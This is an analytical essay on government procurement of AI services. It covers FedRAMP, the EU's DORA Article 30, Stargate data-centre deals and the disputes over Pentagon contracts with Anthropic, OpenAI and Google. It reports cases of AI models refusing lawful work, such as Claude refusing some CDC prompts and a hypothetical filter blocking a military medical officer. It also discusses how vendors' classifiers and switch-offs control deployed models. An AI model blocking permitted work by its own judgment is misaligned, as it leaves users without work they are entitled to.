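Capacity at peak demand is easy to overlook when an agency pays by use. Under the discount agreement that GSA and Anthropic announced in October 2026, agencies pay for what they consume and have no minimum purchase, as MeriTalk reported. Agencies avoid paying for idle subscriptions, but a price per use doesn't by itself pay anyone to keep spare chips ready. Past traffic is also a poor guide to peak demand, because use can grow quickly. Anthropic reported in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that federal civilian use of Claude grew about 20-fold in a year.

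Suppose the benefits agency sends 1,000 questions a minute in a normal month and 4,000 in the month when enrolment closes, and that reserving capacity costs $100,000 a month for each 1,000 questions a minute. Reserving the extra capacity all year would cost $3.6 million, and reserving it only for the enrolment month would cost $300,000. The agency could also reserve no extra capacity and let its staff wait. Any of these might be sensible, but if the contract has no such row, the agency gets the third by default.

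A thief with a copy of a model's weights, its trained parameters, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights belong to the developer, so rules written to protect government data don't clearly cover their theft. The agency still has an interest in protecting them, because if the developer has adapted a model for the agency's security work, a stolen copy would let an adversary study how that tool behaves. The row for weights needs to name both the developer and the cloud company, because the developer may decide who can open the files while the cloud company decides who can access the machines.

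The staffing row also binds the agency. Only engineers with clearances can repair a system on a classified network, and the government grants those clearances, so a developer can't fix a shortage within a week by hiring. If the agency is slow to sponsor engineers for vetting, the developer has a fair excuse when no cleared engineer is available on a Sunday night.

### What FedRAMP and the impact levels already assign

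FedRAMP has long made cloud companies put part of this assignment in writing. Its older guidance had each provider draw an authorisation boundary, a diagram of the system's parts and its connections to outside services. FedRAMP said the diagram showed what the provider controlled, what it got from other companies and what the customer controlled. A draft of that guidance required any outside service that handled federal data either to sit inside the boundary or to run in a system with its own authorisation at the same level.

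For each security control, such as disabling inactive accounts, the provider then ticked boxes in FedRAMP's security plan template to show whether responsibility lay with the provider, the customer, both, or an already authorised service from which the provider inherited the control. The customer's responsibilities also went into the Customer Responsibility Matrix, which is the closest existing document to the specimen table, though it covers only security.

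FedRAMP replaced much of this in June 2026 with its Consolidated Rules, which most existing services must follow from 2027. It now calls its own approval "certification" and leaves "authorisation" to the agency that uses the service. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the provider decides what the assessment covers, but must include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For each outside component within that scope, the provider must document how and why it uses the component and what protects the data. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud companies, describes the change as giving the provider authority over scope.

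In return, the provider must explain more. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) replaces the old security plan. For every applicable rule, the provider must explain how it complies, or why it doesn't and what risk that creates for customers, and an independent assessor must check the explanation. Providers on the older of FedRAMP's two routes must also show which controls they inherit from another cloud. Since November 2026, FedRAMP (2026) has listed each service's outside components on its public Marketplace pages, so an agency can look up some of the companies behind a product before it signs a contract.

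Agencies also have duties. FedRAMP (2026) requires each agency to review the provider's security instructions, apply the relevant settings and make its own decision to authorise the service, but only advises agencies to consider the outside components. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) sets out what providers must include in those instructions, including how to open, run and close the top-level administrator accounts that control a customer's whole service. An agency that leaves such an account open after an official departs cannot easily blame the vendor.

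These rules allocate responsibility for security much better than responsibility for keeping the service running. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), providers must now report an incident only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. An outage that leaves the data intact doesn't meet that test. The GSA clause does count threats to availability, so a contractor may have no FedRAMP report to reuse for such an outage.

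FedRAMP also bars an agency from requiring further information from a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The rule spares vendors from answering the same questions for dozens of agencies. But a contracting officer who wants a yearly outside test of model-weight security may first have to persuade a senior official.

The Defense Department's impact levels also assign some duties. Level 6, which is for secret material, requires clearances for the people who run the cloud. This requirement covers staffing at the cloud host but not at the developer.

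A required level can also settle other rows without negotiation. At levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified material, Anthropic lists only selected Claude models, all in Amazon's government cloud. A defence office that needs level 5 and buys Claude through a cloud platform must therefore use Amazon's government cloud and choose from fewer models, but it still has no reserved chips.

FedRAMP now sorts certifications into Classes A to D, partly to avoid confusion with the impact levels. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* says the classes reflect the scope and depth of the assessment material, not the overall quality of security. An agency that requires a higher class in a contract therefore gets more evidence, but still has to review it.

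### Article 30, a mandatory list for banks

DORA applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. It doesn't govern a ministry's purchase of AI, but Article 30 is an example of what a legislature can make a buyer put in writing. The parties' rights and duties must be "clearly allocated and set out in writing", in a single document that includes the service level agreement. The article requires a shorter list of terms in every technology contract and a longer one in contracts for services that support a critical or important function.

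| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A full description of the services, and whether and how the supplier may subcontract critical ones | The supplier's cooperation in the bank's security tests |
| Where | The regions or countries of the service and the data, with advance notice of a move | None |
| Performance | Service levels | Precise targets, and notice of anything that could prevent the supplier from meeting them |
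| Failure | Help with incidents, free or at a price agreed beforehand | Contingency plans that the supplier has tested |
| Inspection | Cooperation with the bank's regulators | Access, inspection and audit by the bank, its appointee or the regulator |
| Leaving | Return of data, including after insolvency; termination rights and notice periods | A transition period in which the supplier keeps working |

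A bank that followed the list would have to consider two of the four starred rows. Tested contingency plans ought to cover emergency power, and precise performance targets ought to expose a shortage of capacity. The article doesn't cover model weights or cleared staff, or require the bank to name the owner of each building. Article 29 separately requires the bank to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring a critical service.

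Much of the list's value probably comes from the fact that it is compulsory. A large cloud company can tell one benefits office that no other customer asks for inspection rights, but it can't use that argument with a European bank because every bank in the EU has to ask for them.

DORA also covers suppliers that are too important to penalise. European authorities can designate a supplier as critical, based partly on whether it has real alternatives and how hard it would be to move data and work elsewhere. A designated supplier gets a Lead Overseer, which can inspect it, examine the security of its data centres and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses a recommendation without a good explanation, the overseer must normally name it publicly. Banks can therefore keep using the service while the overseer presses the supplier to improve it. An agency with a single AI vendor mostly has to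 apply that pressure itself.

### When the state owns or helps pay for the infrastructure

The strongest form of the argument is that the government should own all or part of the infrastructure. At a government-owned, contractor-operated site, the government owns the buildings and equipment and hires a company to run them. The US Energy Department has long organised most of its national laboratories this way. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer at one of these laboratories, Los Alamos.

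On such a machine, the state has already paid for the chips, can decide whose work runs first, and would keep the hardware if the developer left. But the developer still owns the model's weights, which sit in a building it doesn't control. That makes the weight-security row harder to write, and the developer loses whatever protection it gets from running the model only in its own cloud.

National data-centre deals assign responsibilities more loosely. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries as part of Stargate, its data-centre programme with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and aimed for ten projects in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025). It offered to help governments build data centres at home, provide a version of ChatGPT for their citizens and keep investing in security, including the physical security of data centres. Partner countries would also invest in the wider Stargate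 project. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* reported that OpenAI and the governments would both provide funding. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would supply the electricity, reserve capacity for public services or restore a failed site.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) describes a role for each company but does not commit OpenAI to buying any computing capacity. The British company Nscale would expand its data-centre capacity, Nvidia would provide the chips, and OpenAI's models would run on them for uses such as critical public services and national security. OpenAI undertook only to "explore offtake", meaning to consider buying the output, of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential for 31,000 later.

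OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. A spokesperson told ITPro that the project would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment (*OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning applications and no construction of data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy government chief information officer, thought OpenAI was also limiting its risk before a stock-market listing and perhaps pressing ministers for clearer support. The published wording gave the British government little to enforce.

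Another of Nscale's British sites has had problems with its electricity supply. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) says that Microsoft withdrew in October as the main tenant of a planned data centre in Essex, amid delays in connecting it to the grid. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) gives the same cause. Microsoft was able to leave, but a public authority with one vendor and one site might have had to wait for the grid connection.

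Construction of Stargate UAE has gone much further. The one-gigawatt project is the first phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned five gigawatts of computing capacity. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models.

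In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In September Reuters reported that officials were likely to spread the project's later phases over several sites and were considering underground halls, air defences, and extra backup power and cooling (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. If Reuters' sources are right, officials were still considering extra backup power for one of the world's largest AI projects more than a year after its announcement.

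The companies have described construction in some detail. Khazna Data Centers, which is building the campus, expected to hand over the first capacity in 2026, with a target of 200 megawatts that year. Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, told Khaleej Times (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026) that the campus also depends on power generation, transmission and distribution beyond Khazna's own work. Public statements contain much less detail about who must restore a ministry's service if a missile hits a power line instead of the data centre, which a ministry relying on the site would want to know.

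The financial ties are still growing. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported in November that OpenAI had signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A state that is OpenAI's customer, its data-centre partner and perhaps an investor gets more information and influence than an ordinary buyer, but it also has more to lose from penalising the company.

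### Cost, slower upgrades, blame and chips

Each obligation assigned in a contract costs money to meet, and a government that helps pay for construction also shares the risk of overruns. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, put the cost of Stargate UAE at more than $30 billion in January 2026. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that this was 50 per cent above the first forecast. Cabral applies the figure to the whole five-gigawatt development, but Reuters applies it only to the first gigawatt. If Reuters is right, the full development could cost far more.

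Owning a data centre makes sense for few agencies, but a table assigning responsibility for each layer costs much less. An agency can also follow DORA's example and reserve the long list of requirements for services it can't do without, so a tool that drafts press releases wouldn't need a generator test.

The specimen table mostly avoids the slow upgrades that supporters of a single point of responsibility warn about, because it lists parties and evidence instead of chips and buildings. Article 30 requires only the region or country, plus advance notice of a move. FedRAMP's new rules take a similar approach. According to FedRAMP's summary, providers now notify customers of significant changes instead of requesting approval. The contracting agency still takes a risk, since a notice may arrive too late for it to test the change properly.

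Blame is harder to deal with. Since the Supreme Court's 1918 decision in *United States v. Spearin*, American courts have held that a contractor who follows the government's detailed design is generally not liable if the design proves faulty. An agency that specified two generators could lose its claim if two proved too few. The agency would be safer specifying the result, such as eight hours of service without grid power, and letting the contractor decide how many generators that takes. The contract can also keep the prime contractor liable for every row that another company operates. This combines the two views, and it may give the agency the backup site that Hart's contractor would have skipped. It doesn't work for a site the government owns, because the contractor can truthfully say that the government's own building failed.

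A government that owns its machines still depends on its chip supplier. The British and Emirati projects both relied on Nvidia, and the UAE had to make commitments to Washington to get the chips. A government can keep using its own machines after a dispute with the model's developer, but it will need new ones within a few years and may have to buy them from the same supplier. Choosing a model that runs on more than one make of chip would reduce this dependence more than owning the machines does. Anthropic sells Claude through both Amazon and Google, which each design their own chips, so an agency could ask which chips process its queries and whether the service could move to others in a shortage.

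## Who should control the safeguards: the vendor or the government

The company or agency that operates an AI service can read the questions sent to it, change its filters and switch it off, while a party with only a written promise about how others will use the model can do none of these things. The choice of host in a contract therefore does much to determine who can enforce a safety limit.

### What the operator can do

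A vendor can limit a model in three ways. It can train the model to decline certain requests, and that training stays in every copy. It can run filters around the model, often using classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor large ones and may block specific actions. It can also write a usage policy into the contract, which works only if the customer complies or someone notices a violation.

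The Pentagon's two best-documented arrangements combine these methods differently. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national-security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In February 2026 it agreed to use OpenAI's models on classified networks. Most of the table's facts about Claude Gov come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which treated them as undisputed. The facts about OpenAI come from the company's own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

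| Means of control | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model before delivery | OpenAI trains the model and will not supply one without safety training |
| Filters and monitoring | Software records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them and the software cannot block anything | OpenAI runs the classifiers and can update them |
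| Written limits | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with limits that refer to existing law and policy |
| Switching off | Anthropic says it has no means of doing so | OpenAI runs the safeguards in the cloud, so it could probably block requests or cut off access |

Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility, technical control or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). But the court observed in an April order, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough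 that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. A vendor that doesn't host its model can therefore change it only by delivering a new version, which the customer can test first.

If another company runs the service, its rules may replace the developer's. In 2023 OpenAI's terms forbade military use, but the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. TechRadar reports that Microsoft's cloud was not subject to OpenAI's policies.

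### The Defense Department's case for any lawful use

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set out its position in a strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

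In the memo, Hegseth also directed the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. This deadline affects safeguards because a new model may refuse different requests from the old one, and the department would have at most a month to find out which. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

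Hegseth's main argument in the memo was about speed. During the dispute with Anthropic, he and other officials appealed to democratic authority. The argument is that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces and is accountable to Congress and the courts, but have no say over who runs an AI company. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

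This argument is strongest when a company forbids something the law clearly permits, and weaker when Congress hasn't yet considered what AI makes possible, because "lawful" then includes anything nobody has thought to prohibit. The department is also the first to judge what is lawful, and often the only one to do so before it acts. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle such questions instead of leaving them to a contract between the department and one vendor.

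The department also argues that a supplier might disable a system during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, stressed the operational uncertainty when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. In an example from the appeals court's opinion, an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas mission, and the department and its prime contractor feared that Anthropic might make the software stop working and endanger soldiers (as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*). Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular operation.

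Anthropic had no way to switch off Claude Gov, so the fear of a vendor shutdown, though reasonable in general, applies poorly to it. Anthropic could have delivered a more restrictive update or stopped delivering updates, but either would have taken effect more slowly than a shutdown. A vendor that hosts its own model, or runs the filters in front of it, can interrupt service much faster.

### Anthropic's case for two written bans

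Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He asked for two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, and its policy for the department allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

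Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is mainly technical. He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons, though the weapons may one day be critical to national defence. He also wrote that the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability. Stating this limit is like stating a crane's maximum load, which few people would say gives the manufacturer a veto over the building site.

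He objected to mass surveillance because the law is out of date. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for a great many people. His argument is a judgement about what the law should be, so the department's democratic objection applies more strongly to it. Anthropic also raised a technical concern in its emails to the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

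According to Common Dreams, a few hours before Amodei published his statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on X that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If both sides rule out the same conduct, they mostly disagree about who decides whether a particular programme counts as that conduct. An explicit ban lets the vendor argue that a programme breaks the contract even if government lawyers have approved it. If the contract contains only a promise to obey the law, the vendor has little basis to object after that approval.

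Anthropic's approach has a serious practical weakness. The district court called the company's usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model. Anthropic might have learned of a violation only from a newspaper. Amodei's statement also doesn't specify how many people a programme must cover before surveillance becomes "mass".

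According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department rejected the two bans and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk; an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic was still contesting it in November.

### OpenAI's agreement and its wording

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February and published some of the wording the next day. It named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The published clauses are narrower than these red lines.

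The main clause lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI has not published definitions of the last two phrases, and the clause does not specify whether the protocols are OpenAI's or the department's.

The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so it might be able to narrow the ban by changing that policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. Tillipman finds limited support for this in the published wording. The contract cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version.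 But the phrase "Department policy" has no date, and any sentence that would settle the matter is unpublished.

The February text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. A programme with any constraint might have been allowed, and records sold by data brokers might not have counted as private. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the department added two sentences on 2 March. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the department agrees that the first prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data.

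The word "intentionally" could leave incidental surveillance outside the prohibition. Suppose an analyst investigating a foreign smuggling ring asks the model to identify everyone in contact with the ring, and the answer includes profiles of 300 Americans. The department could say that no intentional surveillance took place because the analyst didn't set out to watch them. Tillipman warns that the qualifier may negate the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to cover such foreseeable by-products or sets rules for handling them. Anthropic's emails had described almost the same risk.

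The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" has two possible meanings. It may add that the law also forbids such surveillance, in which case the ban doesn't depend on the law. Or it may limit the ban to what the law already forbids, which would allow any surveillance the department considers lawful. Tillipman thinks the agreement's structure supports the second reading, with the government as interpreter.

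By contrast, the amendment's sentence on bought data probably goes further than existing law. Buying such data is largely legal, as Amodei complained, so a ban on using it to track Americans would otherwise achieve little. The amendment therefore probably limits the deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased records but does little about what a search turns up by accident. OpenAI also says the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services, but it hasn't published a clause requiring one.

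OpenAI relies more on its control of the system than on these words. It supplies the models only through the cloud, runs the safety stack with what it calls "full discretion", and involves engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. This restriction would keep the model off a drone that has to work without a connection, but it wouldn't stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets for people to approve, as Claude reportedly did within Palantir's Maven system during the campaign in Iran.

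OpenAI and Anthropic have each criticised the weak part of the other's approach. OpenAI wrote that other labs had reduced their technical guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, which matches the court's description of Claude Gov. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reported that Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo.

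### When the filter blocks a lawful request

Suppose a medical officer preparing a military base to withstand a biological attack asks the model how a certain pathogen would spread through the barracks. His request is lawful, but a filter meant to stop people from making biological weapons blocks it. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and nobody had to decide whose contract terms prevailed.

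Under Hegseth's memo, the officer should get his answer. But the memo is an instruction to officials, and a company only has to follow the terms it signs. Even a signed "any lawful use" clause may not be enough, because it lets the government use the service for any lawful purpose but doesn't require the vendor to make the service perform every task. For example, a contract can allow an army to use a translation service for all lawful purposes without requiring the vendor to support Pashto.

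To be sure of winning, the department would need a term about refusals. GSA proposed one for civilian agencies in its March draft, which Tillipman quotes as barring AI systems from refusing work because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". The Pentagon proposed another in a document that asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, a news site, obtained the document by suing for the department's AI contracts. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the document expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal and that both sides signed a related paper on 6 February. OpenAI says that the document was an early draft and that the department removed the phrase at its request. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Even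 if the phrase had stayed in, the officer would have had no specific refusal rate to cite.

The officer's question falls outside both bans in Anthropic's terms, so the contract allows it. Claude Gov's monitoring software couldn't have blocked it either, though the model might still have refused because of its training. Amodei didn't promise in his statement to retrain the model if that happened. If an analyst instead asked for files on thousands of Americans, compiled from purchased records, the ban would apply even though the request was lawful. But the analyst would still get the files unless the model refused.

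OpenAI's published text does not resolve this dispute. The officer can cite "all lawful purposes" and "operational requirements", while OpenAI can cite "safety and oversight protocols" and its discretion over the safety stack. That discretion appears in OpenAI's description of the deal, not in the clauses it has quoted. Tillipman concludes that which provision controls depends on language nobody has made public. Until the parties agree, the block stays in place because OpenAI runs the filter.

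A contract drafter could settle most of this in a few lines by stating who may lift a block, for which subjects, and within how many hours. The officer might then get his answer the same day, and OpenAI could still keep a few filters in place for everyone.

### Whether operating control binds more than a written ban

Tillipman finds it ironic that the Pentagon objected to a private company restricting its use of AI, then accepted a deal that may restrict that use more. Anthropic's bans covered two subjects, and Anthropic could have complained only after a violation. OpenAI's classifiers can stop a request on any subject OpenAI chooses before the model answers it, and OpenAI says it can update the classifiers.

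This argument is convincing for dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon, which a classifier can recognise from the words. It is less convincing for OpenAI's red lines, which depend on facts outside the conversation. A request to match a list of phone numbers to names looks the same whether the numbers belong to foreign agents or American protesters. Blocking every such request would prevent a lot of lawful intelligence work, but allowing them all would let through surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to tell the difference, but only if the department lets them see enough of the mission.

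The main reply to Tillipman's point is that this control lasts only as long as the government tolerates it, and she supplies much of the evidence herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. Tillipman reads Hegseth's demand for models free of usage-policy constraints as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms.

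How long a department tolerates a vendor's filters will probably depend on its alternatives. If it has three approved models, it can move work away from the one that refuses most often, but if it has only one, it has to accept that model's filters or do without. OpenAI's operating control is therefore strongest when its customer has no other model to use, which is also when the customer has most reason to resent that control. A written ban is harder to enforce from day to day, but it lasts as long as the contract and doesn't depend on the vendor having the best model.

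The OpenAI deal also leaves in place the danger the Pentagon complained of. Tillipman suggests that the government accepted the deal's structure because it eliminates the risk of the vendor disabling the system during an operation. But while the deal may take away OpenAI's right to overrule a lawful decision, OpenAI still has the technical means to interrupt one. It could even do so by accident, if a classifier update started blocking a type of request that a military unit had relied on the day before.

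### Later agreements for classified networks

In April 2026 Google agreed to terms that address the officer's problem more directly. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* relays a report by The Information, based on one unnamed source, that the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. It reportedly also requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. A blocked medical officer could therefore cite the contract when asking for a change. The published accounts don't mention a deadline, so he might still have to wait.

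Google's contract also addresses the two uses that Anthropic wanted to ban. Under its terms, mass surveillance at home is not an intended use of the system, which "should not be used" for it, and the same goes for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said this wording has no legal weight because it signals that such use is unwelcome without making it a breach. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily put a person between identifying a target and firing. Google hosts at least part of the service, so it has some of the same technical means as OpenAI, but it has apparently promised to use them as the government asks.

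On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Reflection, and Oracle joined the list. The announcement refers to "lawful operational use". The terms seem to vary, since Google reportedly promised to adjust its filters, although The Decoder presumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. According to an unnamed person cited in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), one company's agreement calls for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties.

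The contracts remain mostly hidden. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the four deals the department made in 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that only one of the documents, OpenAI's, concerned deployment on classified networks. In September, Biddle was still waiting for the government to release the equivalent documents for the other companies.

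Nvidia and Reflection offer the government a way to avoid the vendor's control altogether, because both work on open models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that users can inspect and modify such models, though Reflection had not yet released one. If the department ran an open model on its own servers, its engineers could remove the filter that blocked the medical officer and retrain the model if it still refused. The developer couldn't switch the model off or see how the department used it. The department would have to build and test its own safeguards, and no outside company could notice if it chose not to.

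## One vendor or several: the case for each

An agency with three approved models depends less on any one vendor's filters, but it has also gone through three security reviews, connected three services to its files and trained its staff on three products. Economists debated whether a public buyer should rely on one supplier long before governments bought language models.

### What one vendor can offer

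The simplest advantage of using one vendor is price. A company that expects all of an agency's orders can spread its setup and support costs over more of them, so it can afford a larger discount. The agency also avoids a second security review and probably a second contract. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the FAR can take two years to award.

An agency can also integrate one model more deeply than several. Suppose the benefits office connects a model to its case files, writes instructions for forty kinds of letter and adjusts them until the drafts are right. Another model will respond differently to the same instructions, so supporting both would mean doing much of the work twice and testing every change on both models. Errors would also be harder to trace if one vendor's model extracted the figures from a claim and another's drafted the decision.

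With a single vendor, fewer companies hold sensitive data. If each vendor has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, and the risks are independent, giving the same files to two vendors raises the chance of a theft to almost 4 per cent. If the agency instead divides the files evenly between them, a breach is still about twice as likely, but each one exposes half as much. The risk of a breach is therefore a good reason not to copy data to several companies, but a weaker reason to hire only one.

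A supplier may also want exclusivity before it builds something for the government alone. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) describes "dedicated assets", investments that would leave the supplier with a lot of spare capacity if one customer stopped buying. A classified data centre is a likely example. The paper cites a study by the economist Paul Joskow of 277 contracts between coal mines and electric utilities, which found that the parties signed longer contracts when they had invested more in serving each other. Joskow's finding supports a long commitment, but that commitment need not be exclusive. An agency could promise a minimum purchase to the company that builds the data centre and still buy from others.

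### What a second vendor adds

A buyer can refuse a bad price only if it can go elsewhere or do without. GAO reports that the Army received proposals for targeting software on a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected the price and began looking for cheaper licences. An agency whose caseworkers already use a model every day would find it much harder to refuse a high price.

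Using several vendors also lets agencies compare models. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to models from different companies, and GSA runs the same tests on the leading ones over time. GSA officials told GAO that they need the results to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. An agency with one model can compare a new version only with the old one, and won't learn whether a rival's model could do the same work for less. A senior GSA official compared today's market with the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to a product that could be overtaken, as AltaVista was.

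A second vendor gives the agency somewhere to send its work if the first one has an outage, goes out of business or loses the government's approval. This helps less if both vendors depend on the same infrastructure. Eyre's Biden-era paper *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* notes that three companies dominate cloud computing and that Nvidia controls 80 to 95 per cent of the market for designing the most important AI chips. An agency could buy from two model developers that both run in the same data centre.

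The political argument for using several vendors is that no single company should have much influence over how the state works. In October, eight months after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had adequately replaced Claude. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, concluded from the dispute that the military couldn't let one company control its rules and policies.

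More vendors would reduce each company's influence, but they would also weaken any safety limits that depend on a company's willingness to refuse. People who trust the government to set limits will see this as an advantage, while people who want vendors to act as a check will see it as a drawback. Vendors may also share commercial interests, such as keeping audit rights narrow, and competition won't help the government get terms that none of them will accept.

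### Demsetz, Williamson and the second round of bidding

In the 1960s most economists thought that governments had to regulate the prices of water, gas and electricity companies, because one company could serve a whole town most cheaply but would charge monopoly prices if unregulated. In 1968 Harold Demsetz argued that the town could instead have companies compete to be its only supplier and choose the one that offered customers the lowest price. With enough bidders, the price would fall to a competitive level before the monopoly began. Crocker and Masten found the same idea in an 1859 paper by Edwin Chadwick, who wanted companies to compete for all of London's water and sewage service at a price per house.

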